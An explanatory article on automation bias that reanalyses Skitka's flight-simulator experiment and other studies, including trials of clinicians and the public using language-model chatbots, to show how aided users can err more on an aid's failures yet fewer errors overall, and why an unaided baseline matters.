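# Automation bias and net error: how to tell whether a decision aid leaves its users better or worse off than no aid

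## Decision aids and the errors people make with them

A decision aid is a system that alerts, diagnoses or recommends while a person makes the final decision. When an airliner's monitoring system reports a fire in one engine, the pilots still choose whether to shut that engine down. Hospital prescribing software warns a doctor who orders a drug that is dangerous for the patient, and the doctor can cancel the order or override the warning. A doctor can also describe a case to a chatbot such as ChatGPT and then record its diagnosis or a different one.

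Organisations introduce decision aids mainly to reduce human error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, gives the example of aviation, where the industry and its regulators pushed to automate more of the cockpit because many accidents were traced to human mistakes. When an aid is right, the benefit can be large. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 senior medical students prescribed from lists that each included one dangerous drug. They missed 49% of those drugs when the software gave no alerts and 8% when it gave correct ones. Newer aids can help too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, and then again after reading an answer with cited sources from CORA, an assistant built on a language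 model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

No decision aid is right every time, and when one fails, people do not always fall back on their own judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to let an aid's output, or the absence of an alert, replace one's own checking of the evidence. This follows the definition that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used in a 1998 study of airline pilots, in which people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information.

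In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) say that following a faulty aid is automation bias only if the user had contrary evidence within practical reach. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction while the flight instruments contradict it shows automation bias. The term does not apply to a pilot who has nothing to check the instruction against, or to an operator whose workload leaves no time to check.

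### Omission and commission errors

An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it. In some of Lyell and colleagues' scenarios, the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug. The students could open a standard drug reference from the same screen, and the researchers had told them to double-check the alerts against it. They missed 78% of the dangerous drugs in these scenarios, compared with 49% when they worked without alerts. A pharmacist had rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

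Students missed the drug 49% of the time without the aid and 78% of the time when the aid was silent, so many who missed it under the silent system would have missed it anyway. Nobody can tell from a single miss whether the silence caused it. That takes a comparison with unaided people, which here puts the excess at about 29 percentage points. The excess may not all be omission error, because the same scenarios contained a false alarm about a safe drug, which may have led some students to think they had already found the problem.

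A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice even though other available evidence contradicts it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes one from a hospital ward. A doctor had ordered 300 mg of Dilantin, an anti-seizure drug, but the automated dispensing cabinet's screen showed 300 mg of long-acting diltiazem, a heart drug. The nurse noticed that the screen did not match the patient's medication record, but followed the screen. Staff caught the error the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

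Pilots have made similar errors in simulators. In a 1992 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues recount, an automated checklist instructed pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with one quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

The evidence on chatbots is newer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that offered ChatGPT's suggestions on six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using such models critically. Half got error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, even though consulting the chatbot was optional and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants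 did so. Because both groups had the chatbot, the trial compares error-free advice with advice containing planted errors and doesn't show how physicians would have scored without a chatbot.

### Complacency and under-reliance

Complacency is poor monitoring of an aid that the user thinks is reliable. It overlaps with automation bias, and many writers use the two terms loosely, but the nurse showed automation bias without complacency. She looked at both sources and saw the conflict, but gave too much weight to the screen. Complacency can also occur without error, as when a controller stops checking a system that happens to work perfectly all week.

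Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias from strong. In weak automation bias, the user never consults the evidence that contradicts the aid, which makes the bias hard to tell from complacency. In strong automation bias, the user has taken in the contrary evidence and follows the aid anyway. One might object that such a user may just be deferring sensibly to a system with a better record. They reply that the user's confidence in his own judgement doesn't settle whether he should defer. A loan officer who is unsure of his judgement, but knows that the scoring system handles applicants like this one badly, still has good reason not to follow it.

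The opposite error is under-reliance, in which users reject the aid's advice when it is right. Lyell's students overrode correct warnings in 8% of scenarios, often because the patient regularly took the drug. Physicians using CORA made 171 decisions in which they started out wrong and the assistant was right, and in 61 of these they failed to adopt the right answer. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the habit of discounting a system after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. The consequences can be as grave as those of trusting too much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot missile system, where operators tended to trust the machine, with the Navy's AEGIS combat system, where a bias against the automation led to harm.

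A group of users can both over-rely and under-rely on a decision aid in the same afternoon. Telling them to trust the aid less may therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

### Why people follow an aid that is wrong

Researchers have proposed four main causes of automation bias, and the evidence for them is uneven. In experiments that directly varied the machine's apparent authority, people's reliance on it changed. Experiments that varied responsibility and the demands on attention had mixed results. The fourth proposed cause, that people are saving mental effort, is probably the most familiar, but the evidence for it is mostly correlational. In a 2017 review, Lyell and colleagues thought it was still unclear which of the proposed causes were genuine and in what circumstances.

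According to the effort account, people are "cognitive misers" who accept a ready answer because checking is work. Consistent with this, experiments have found that people who look up less of the verifying information make more commission errors. But in other experiments, some people looked up everything they needed and still followed the wrong advice. Skitka's flight-simulator data also fit this account poorly. Participants with the aid rated the task as just as difficult, and their own effort as just as great, as participants without it did, so if they were saving effort, they did not notice it.

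The second proposal is that people treat the machine as a teammate and make less effort, as they tend to do when they share a job. In one study that Skitka cites, people asked to think of uses for an everyday object produced a quarter fewer ideas in groups of three than they did alone. Her own participants made more errors of both kinds if they agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility. But they answered that question after the session, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than why they did it. Direct tests have had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias when they made people accountable for their accuracy. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on airline pilots, only a difference between pilots who reported feeling accountable and those who did not.

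Authority has the cleanest experiment behind it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Klingbeil and others in which people played a trust game with strangers and judged for themselves whether each partner would cooperate. Among players who thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. The study shows that the label alone can override a judgement a person has already formed, but a game between strangers is quite different from work in a cockpit or on a hospital ward. Earlier work by Skitka's group also found only a weak link between thinking computers superior and making commission errors. Chatbots might strengthen the effect because they write fluently and confidently,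 but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly.

The fourth cause is attention drawn elsewhere, which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained most fully in a 2010 paper. They treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of one process. A person who has come to trust an aid and has other things to do shifts attention away from the raw evidence, such as the gauges, the drug reference or the scan itself. The person may visibly stop looking, or may look at the evidence but barely register it, which would explain the people who looked up everything and erred anyway. Since the aid is usually right, the lapse usually does no harm and the habit grows, a development known as learned carelessness. When the user notices a failure, this development is interrupted, and trust drops sharply and then slowly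 recovers.

A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks such as reading scans and heart traces, which suggests that divided attention is not the full explanation. Human-factors researchers had long believed that the bias appeared mainly when people juggled several tasks. In the prescribing experiment, interrupting the students made no detectable difference. Nor did longer and more complicated scenarios, but these were a poor test because students without any alerts found them hardly more difficult than the short ones. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach and colleagues had pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice turned a correct judgement into an incorrect one in 38 of 560 estimates, about 7%, with or without a time limit, but the pathologists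 who followed bad advice made larger errors under the limit. That comparison is only descriptive and comes from a small subset, but it suggests that time pressure may affect the size of errors more than their frequency.

Alberdi and co-authors (2009) argue that what looks like complacency in users of decision aids is often the result of reasoning under uncertainty. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose 10 prescriptions in 100 contain an error, and the software flags 9 of the 10 with no false alarms. Of the 91 unflagged prescriptions, one contains an error. A doctor who checks those 91 less carefully than she would check unscreened prescriptions is using real information, but she is also more likely to miss the remaining error.

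### Fewer errors, and still worse off

The same logic makes an aid hard to judge. In an invented set of 100 cases, unaided people get 20 wrong, spread evenly. The aid is right on 90 and wrong on 10, and its users usually follow it.

| | Cases | Errors without the aid | Errors with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | 90 | 18 | 5 |
| Aid is wrong | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| All cases | 100 | 20 | 11 |

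The aid cuts total errors from 20 to 11, but on the 10 cases where it fails, the same users make 6 errors instead of 2. Skitka and her co-workers measured this pattern in a flight simulator. Users cannot avoid these extra errors by ignoring the aid when it fails, because they do not know in advance which cases those are.

So an argument about whether an aid leaves people "worse off" can go on indefinitely if the two sides mean different things by it. There are at least five meanings:

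- Users are worse off on the aid's failures if they make more errors than unaided people on the cases that the aid gets wrong.
- They are worse off in total if they make more errors than unaided people over the whole set of cases.
- They are worse off in cost if the errors that the aid adds do more harm than the errors it removes, whatever the numbers of each.
- Particular users are worse off if the aid raises their own error rate, even while the average for the group improves.
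- Users are worse off over time if continued use leaves them making more errors than they made at the start, with the aid or without it.

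## The flight-simulator experiment that compared aided and unaided people

Two of these meanings lead to opposite conclusions about an experiment by Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Participants with a decision aid did far worse than unaided participants on the events where the aid failed, but somewhat better over the whole session. The poor performance when the aid failed became well known, but people often leave out the overall advantage when they describe the experiment.

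The experiment is the first of the five studies in Skitka's NASA report. Eighty undergraduates, tested one at a time, used a NASA computer program that simulates the steering and monitoring tasks of a commercial flight. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their own aircraft lined up with a moving circle. This task needed the most constant attention. Meanwhile, they watched a map and a set of gauges. When their aircraft passed a waypoint on the map, they pressed one of two buttons, depending on the waypoint's colour. When a gauge moved into a red zone, they pressed the button for that gauge, and when three did so at once, they pressed a reset button. A gauge returned to a safe reading after ten seconds, so anyone who hadn't responded by then had missed the event.

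Each participant flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes and met 100 events, an average of one every 40 seconds: 22 waypoints, 22 triple-gauge events and 56 single-gauge events. Half of the participants also had a monitoring aid, a message panel in one corner of the screen that announced events and recommended what to do. It handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted on another six. The researchers told this group in advance that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, and that the other instruments were always right. The other half had no panel and heard nothing about one.

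### What each group got right

Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one person followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

Both kinds of failure meet Jovchevski and colleagues' condition for automation bias, which is that contrary evidence was within practical reach. The gauges and map were on the screen the whole time. The unaided group also had to steer and still responded to 97% of the unannounced events, so ten seconds was generally enough time to use them.

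On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, the aided participants did better instead, averaging 83.03 right to the unaided participants' 71.85. Over all 100 events, the aided group averaged 88.67 right and the unaided group 83.68.

The aided group's total is the sum of 83.03 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events, 3.56 unannounced events noticed, and 2.08 wrong directives resisted.

83.03 + 3.56 + 2.08 = 88.67

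Skitka gives no separate unaided figure for the wrong directives, because the unaided group never received them. Subtracting the 71.85 ordinary events and the 5.82 unannounced events from the unaided total of 83.68 leaves 6.01, so the unaided group apparently got credit for all six wrong directives, with the extra 0.01 due to rounding.

| | Events | Right with the aid | Right without the aid | Difference |
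|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid's directive wrong | 6 | 2.08 | 6.01 (by subtraction) | −3.93 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The unaided group made clearly fewer errors when the aid failed, but the aided group made fewer errors overall. Per 100 events, the aid prevented about 11 errors where it worked and added about 6 where it didn't, so its users made roughly 11 errors instead of 16.

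The users added little to that total. Someone who obeyed every message and otherwise did nothing would have got 88 events right. The participants made mistakes on about five of the events where the aid was correct and responded correctly to between five and six of those where it failed, so they got less than one more event right than they would have by only obeying. Skitka remarks that their performance almost exactly matched the aid's accuracy. The aided group also steered no better than the unaided group, so the aid did not visibly free up attention for other work.

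The two halves of the result are not equally secure. The difference in missed events is enormous compared with the variation between people. The difference in totals is not. Working back from Skitka's test statistics gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 9.5 events for the aided group's lead, so the true benefit could be close to nothing or nearly twice what she measured. (Her test for missed events lists degrees of freedom that would fit 64 people, against 79 for the totals. The test statistic itself comes out right only with about 79, so this is probably a misprint and no sign of missing participants.)

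### How the total dropped out of the story

The journal version is *Does automation bias decision-making?* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). Its abstract reports that participants without automation "out-performed" those with a very reliable but imperfect aid on a monitoring task. It describes the omission and commission errors but gives no total. Press coverage shows that this is the same experiment. Aviation Today interviewed Skitka for an article in March 2000 and described 80 student volunteers split into two equal groups, with error rates of 65% on wrong prompts, 41% on missing prompts and 3% for people without the aid. These rates equal 3.92, 2.44 and 0.18 out of six.

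Judging by the NASA figures, the aid made people better at the job over the full 100 events, although it made them worse on the events where it failed. A reader who stops at the abstract will probably conclude that it made them worse overall.

Aviation Today went further than the abstract. Its article presented the gap between the groups as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design and left out the 88 events on which the aid had helped. Because it quoted the headline comparison accurately, even a careful reader could not have caught the problem from the article alone.

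More recent summaries also cover only the failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions only omission and commission errors in its sentence on aviation and monitoring tasks. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease consultation, quotes Skitka and co-workers on how automated cues seem to reduce people's effort to seek other information. Both summaries are accurate, and failures are the natural subject in discussions of risk. But a hospital or an airline can't decide from them whether to switch an aid on, because that decision also depends on the events where the aid works.

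The discussion section of Skitka's NASA report misstates the aided group's accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%. The group missed an average of 2.44 of the six, so its accuracy was 59%, which agrees with the 41% error rate in Aviation Today. The 65% probably came from the group's error rate on the wrong directives, which was also 65%. The catalogue abstract of the report repeats the mistake.

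### How the design shaped the totals

The aid failed in 12 of 100 events, or about once every five and a half minutes, which is much more often than designers of cockpit systems aim for. If it had failed less often, it would have had more chances to help, and its total advantage would have grown. At some lower accuracy, the advantage would have disappeared. But rarer failures might also encourage learned carelessness, so that people miss a larger share of them. Skitka tested only one level of accuracy, so these two effects can't be separated using her data.

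The comparison also depends on which events the aid failed on. Unaided participants responded to 97% of the unannounced events but got only about 82% of the ordinary ones right. An aid can add the most errors when it fails on events that people would have handled almost perfectly without it. If the unaided group had gotten only 82% of the twelve failure events right, its total would have been about 82, and the aided group would have led by about seven events instead of five, assuming the aided group did no worse.

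Part of that difference in difficulty comes from the scoring. Skitka counted any button press, even a wrong one, as noticing an unannounced event, but accepted only the correct response on the 88 ordinary events. The mix of events also differed. The six unannounced events included two of each type, while single-gauge events made up more than half of the full 100. If unaided people mostly noticed events but pressed the wrong button, the scoring difference would explain much of the gap. The aid would then have helped largely by showing people which button to press, and less by prompting them to look.

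The lenient scoring probably doesn't change the main conclusion. It applied to both groups, but the unaided group had far more responses on the failure events that it could have helped. Stricter scoring would more likely have widened the aided group's lead than reversed it.

The six wrong directives are a weaker test of alertness than the unannounced events, where both groups had to spot exactly the same thing with no prompt. According to Skitka, the directives in these simulator studies always called for an action, while the gauges generally called for a different action or for none. When the gauges called for none, an unaided person was right simply by doing nothing. The 3.93-event gap in the table is therefore a fair measure of the harm the aid did, but it is weak evidence of which group was more alert.

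### What the participants thought of the aid

Participants underestimated the aid's reliability, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and that 82% of its directives were correct, when about 94% were. They still followed two thirds of the wrong directives.

Within the aided group, though, participants' errors were correlated with their beliefs, which Skitka measured with a questionnaire after the session. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

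| Participant's belief | Correlation with omission errors | Correlation with commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| The aid helped me respond more accurately | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| The aid let me off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| The aid missed a high share of events | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| The aid often gave inappropriate directives | −0.35 | −0.44 |

The negative signs mean that people who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors. Skitka reverses this in her summary, where she writes that those who considered the aid most reliable were least likely to err, and she calls the overall picture somewhat contradictory. But her measure of perceived reliability was an estimate of failures, so a high number meant low reliability. The results in the table are therefore consistent, in that participants who thought more of the aid made more errors with it.

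As with the answers about off-loading responsibility, the errors may have shaped participants' estimates of how often the aid failed. Participants who followed a wrong directive without noticing would not have counted it as a failure, so they would have reported a lower failure rate than those who caught the aid's mistakes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a much larger experiment that found a similar link. In this randomised study, 2,784 people checked AI-labelled suggestions in an annotation task. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if they had more favourable attitudes toward AI or if making a correction took extra effort.

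### Pilots and a false engine fire

Mosier and colleagues ran a comparable test on airline pilots, who might be expected to do better than undergraduates with ten minutes of full practice. The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. According to Aviation Today, they flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire.

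Virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down in the simulator, even though they knew the right procedure. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

This is strong evidence that expertise doesn't protect people from commission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, likewise found complacency in both novices and experts, and found that simple practice did not overcome it. But the engine-fire trial can't show whether professionals make fewer errors overall with an aid than without one. Every pilot had the alerting system, so the trial can't show how many real fires and faults it would have helped them catch, and it gives no total to compare with Skitka's.

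A further NASA study of people working alone or in pairs also supported the student results. On average, participants missed 1.85 and followed 3.25 out of six. That study had no unaided group either.

### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

We can't tell from the simulator results whether people never checked the gauges (weak automation bias) or saw them and followed the computer anyway (strong automation bias). The right fix depends on which it was, because making the gauges more prominent should help people who fail to look but won't do much for those who look and then dismiss what they see.

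Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with three paper scenarios, which she gave to 70, 69 and 61 students. In the first, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The flight computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. After checking that each student understood the conflict, the researchers asked which engine to shut down in 18 variations of the scenario. The variations changed how often the computer and the gauges were each right (90%, 80% or 50% of the time) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

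She scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. Because the variations were balanced, a group with no preference for either source should average zero. The average was 0.01. Students mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. In the other two scenarios, the averages were −0.01 for a car with a possible oil-pressure failure and 0.04 for a nuclear reactor that might be overheating.

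Skitka concluded that people do not discount the gauges when they can see them, so the commission errors in the simulator must come from failing to check. This inference is reasonable, but she reached it by elimination, from scenarios very different from the simulator task. The scenarios stated the conflict in plain words and gave exact reliabilities, and participants did not have to steer or read gauges that reset after ten seconds. Her account of the simulator study includes no record of where participants looked. Some people also do look and still follow the machine, as the nurse with the diltiazem screen did.

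The averages also hide a split in the engine scenario, where one group of students leaned toward the computer, another leaned toward the gauges, and the two cancelled out. Skitka looked for personality traits that might predict which way students leaned. Closed-mindedness was weakly related to following the computer in the engine scenario, but the related trait was intolerance of ambiguity in the car scenario and a preference for order in the reactor scenario. No trait was related in all three, so an employer could not use these traits to screen for people prone to automation bias.

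In both the car and reactor scenarios, one source called for action and the other implied that nothing was wrong. Skitka varied which source did which, and students tended to side with the one that called for action, as she had suspected from the simulator work. In the reactor scenario, the average choice was 0.36 toward the computer when the computer recommended a shutdown, and 0.38 toward the gauges when they did. The preference was strongest when failing to act might release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students showed it when the driver was in a safe neighbourhood, where stopping carried little risk, but not in a dangerous one.

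Every wrong directive in the simulator told people to press something, and a needless press had little consequence. Some of the 3.92 commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for acting over doing nothing, which a paper note or a human voice could have triggered just as well. The pilots' response to the false engine fire is ambiguous for the same reason, since a fire warning is about the strongest call to action in a cockpit. A better test would include wrong advice to do nothing. The omission errors don't have this problem, because they occurred when the aid gave no recommendation and people failed to act.

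### An earlier experiment that found little harm

Ten years before the 1999 paper, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) of the US Federal Aviation Administration made a similar comparison of aided and unaided people and found much less to worry about. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, 40 paid students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each with its altitude printed beside it, moved along two flight paths. The difficult part was noticing when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which happened 24 times. For half of the students, a computer announced 22 of these cases but missed one early in the session and one near the end.

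Aided students missed about as many unannounced conflicts as unaided students, although Thackray and Touchstone had expected them to grow dependent on the alerts and miss more, especially late in the session. Each group had 20 students, and each student faced two unannounced conflicts, one early and one late. Everyone detected the early one. Five aided students and four unaided students missed the late one, so the aided group detected 35 of 40 conflicts and the unaided group detected 36 of 40.

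At first, the aid slowed people down when it failed to announce a conflict. Aided students took 28.2 seconds on average to find the early unannounced conflict, twice the unaided group's 14.1 seconds, and the distribution was heavily skewed, with a few people taking very long. By the end, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap shrank partly because the unaided students had become slower. Their average detection time for all such events rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second. When the aid gave an alert, students located the aircraft in 6.6 seconds, and this time stayed steady over the two hours. Correct alerts therefore saved more time as people tired.

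Time limits may explain much of the apparent contradiction between this result and Skitka's 2.44 misses out of six. In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, a radar conflict stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, so a student who took 28 seconds to find it still got full credit. Skitka's simulator gave people ten seconds to respond to a gauge, so the same delay would have counted as a miss. Both experiments are consistent with the idea that people with an aid check the raw evidence less often, and that this leads to an error only when they run out of time. If so, the time users have to catch a failure is worth learning before anything else about them when assessing an aid.

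Other differences point in the same direction. Thackray and Touchstone told the aided students that an important part of their job was to back up the computer, and they suspected that this kept the students motivated. The radar students also had nothing to steer. Parasuraman and Manzey's review links complacency to conditions where manual tasks compete with monitoring for attention, as the joystick task did in Skitka's experiment. With 20 people per group and two failures each, the radar experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points in detection. It also included no wrong directives, so it offers no evidence on commission errors.

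Thackray and Touchstone warned against reading too much into two hours with students, since future systems would fail far less often and controllers would work with them for years. Later work on the same kind of task supports their caution. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, compared people detecting air traffic conflicts with and without an aid. As in Skitka's experiment, aided people were more accurate than unaided people when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. Lyell and colleagues found the same pattern in their prescribing experiment, where students also acted on the software's false alarms in 52% to 66% of cases, close to the 65% of wrong directives that Skitka's participants followed. Air traffic work evidently doesn't prevent these errors by itself. The longer time limit and the explicit backup role are more likely reasons for the 1989 result, though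 Thackray and Touchstone varied neither.

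## Choosing what to compare the aided user with

Skitka could show that her aid helped overall only because half of her students flew without it. Many experiments on automation bias, including the ChatGPT trial in Pakistan, have no unaided group and compare only correct advice with wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Every mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

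| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are strong evidence that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists, but they don't show whether the aid did more harm than good. At the inexperienced group's two rates, a radiologist would rate about 25 of the 40 test mammograms correctly, or 62%. The aid helped if these radiologists would have scored 55% without suggestions and hurt if they would have scored 70%, but nobody measured their unaided score. Without unaided scores, the effect of experience is also unclear, because the veterans may have been harder to mislead or just better at rating those 12 mammograms.

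The missing number is the unaided baseline, which is how well comparable people judge the same cases without the aid. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, as one would expect from omission errors. On 14 cancer-free cases where the AI had wrongly marked something, the readers correctly cleared 21% without the AI and 39% with it. Without the baseline, that 39% would look like a high rate of commission errors.

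AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of these cancer-free images. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it without the AI, but only two did with the AI, even though the AI had put three prompts on the image. Each prompt carried a suspicion score out of 100, and on this image the scores were 35 or lower. These low scores may have reassured readers about areas that would otherwise have worried them.

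When a user gives the same wrong answer as the aid, the aid may not be the cause. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The AI generated diagnoses in every consultation but displayed them in only about half. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases when they could see it and 38.8% when they couldn't. Most of these matching errors might therefore have happened without the aid, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

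### Four possible comparators

| Aided person compared with | Question |
|---|---|
| The same kind of person with no other help | Does the aid's advice improve decisions? |
| The person with the resources they already use | Would introducing the aid improve on current practice? |
| The aid alone | Does the person add anything to the aid's own answers? |
| Whichever of person and aid does better alone | Is it worth combining the two? |

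Cusacovich and colleagues used the first comparator. They barred both groups from outside references, and the AI raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed a correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. This design isolates the effect of the advice, but working doctors can look things up, so the gain over ordinary practice may well be smaller. The researchers themselves warn that their unaided group doesn't represent usual care.

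A hospital deciding whether to buy an aid needs the second comparator, and has to describe its current practice accurately. That practice may involve more than one person. The Swedish MASAI trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the standard procedure of double reading. Current practice also includes the information people normally have. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists made better diagnoses when they could see the patient's clinical history, so withholding it from the unaided radiologists would make almost any aid look better than it is. Current practice also changes over time. In a 2023 trial of GPT-4, researchers had to tell the control group not to use chatbots, and today many people's usual resources include one.

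Researchers can measure how well the aid would do alone without letting it make any decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) shows how to compare a person alone, a person with AI and AI alone in a study where a person makes every final decision. The researchers only need to randomise which cases come with the AI's recommendation.

The most demanding comparison is with both the unaided person and the aid working alone. Researchers call it synergy when the aided person beats both, and augmentation when the aided person beats the unaided person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives two examples from one team's experiments. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds from photographs, people alone were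 right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Both tasks showed augmentation, but only bird identification showed synergy.

With the aid, the people judging hotel reviews improved from 55% to 69% accuracy. The AI alone reached 73%, and this lack of synergy would matter to someone who could let the AI decide alone. Where law or safety rules out full automation, the shortfall is no reason to withdraw the aid.

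### Why an accurate aid may not help its users

Buyers often know only the aid's own accuracy, which can be a poor guide to how well people will do when they use it. In the best-known example, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. All could use their normal references, and half could also use GPT-4. The researchers scored the physicians' reasoning and proposed next steps as well as their final diagnoses.

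Participants scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the result is consistent with anything from a small harm to a moderate benefit. GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%.

Some of the 16-point gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors with access to it comes from how the doctors used GPT-4, not from their ignoring good advice. The 92% is GPT-4's score with a skilled operator. The researchers had refined a prompt over several attempts and pasted in the full case, which other clinicians had already summarised. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and more than half of those in the GPT-4 group had never used such chatbots or used them less than once a month.

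In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) examined where the accuracy was lost. They gave 1,298 people in the UK short scenarios about everyday medical problems. Participants had to say what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they suspected. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and the NHS website.

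| | Chatbots alone | People using the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users did, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

When Bean and colleagues gave the chatbots the whole scenario, each chatbot named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time. In conversation with participants, the chatbots mentioned one only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. People also missed correct suggestions when they chose what to write down. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and 39% of the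 conditions in people's final answers were correct, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Many of these people had a correct answer on the screen and didn't use it, which is closer to under-reliance than to automation bias. Testing only for people following wrong advice would have missed this problem, and so would testing with simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the user, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and its scores on individual scenarios did not predict those of real people.

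Agarwal and colleagues found a third way that users can fail to benefit from an accurate aid. In their study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's, but their diagnoses did not improve on average, because they got better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. According to the researchers' model, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. Both were based on the same X-ray, so agreement between them was weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings would have been.

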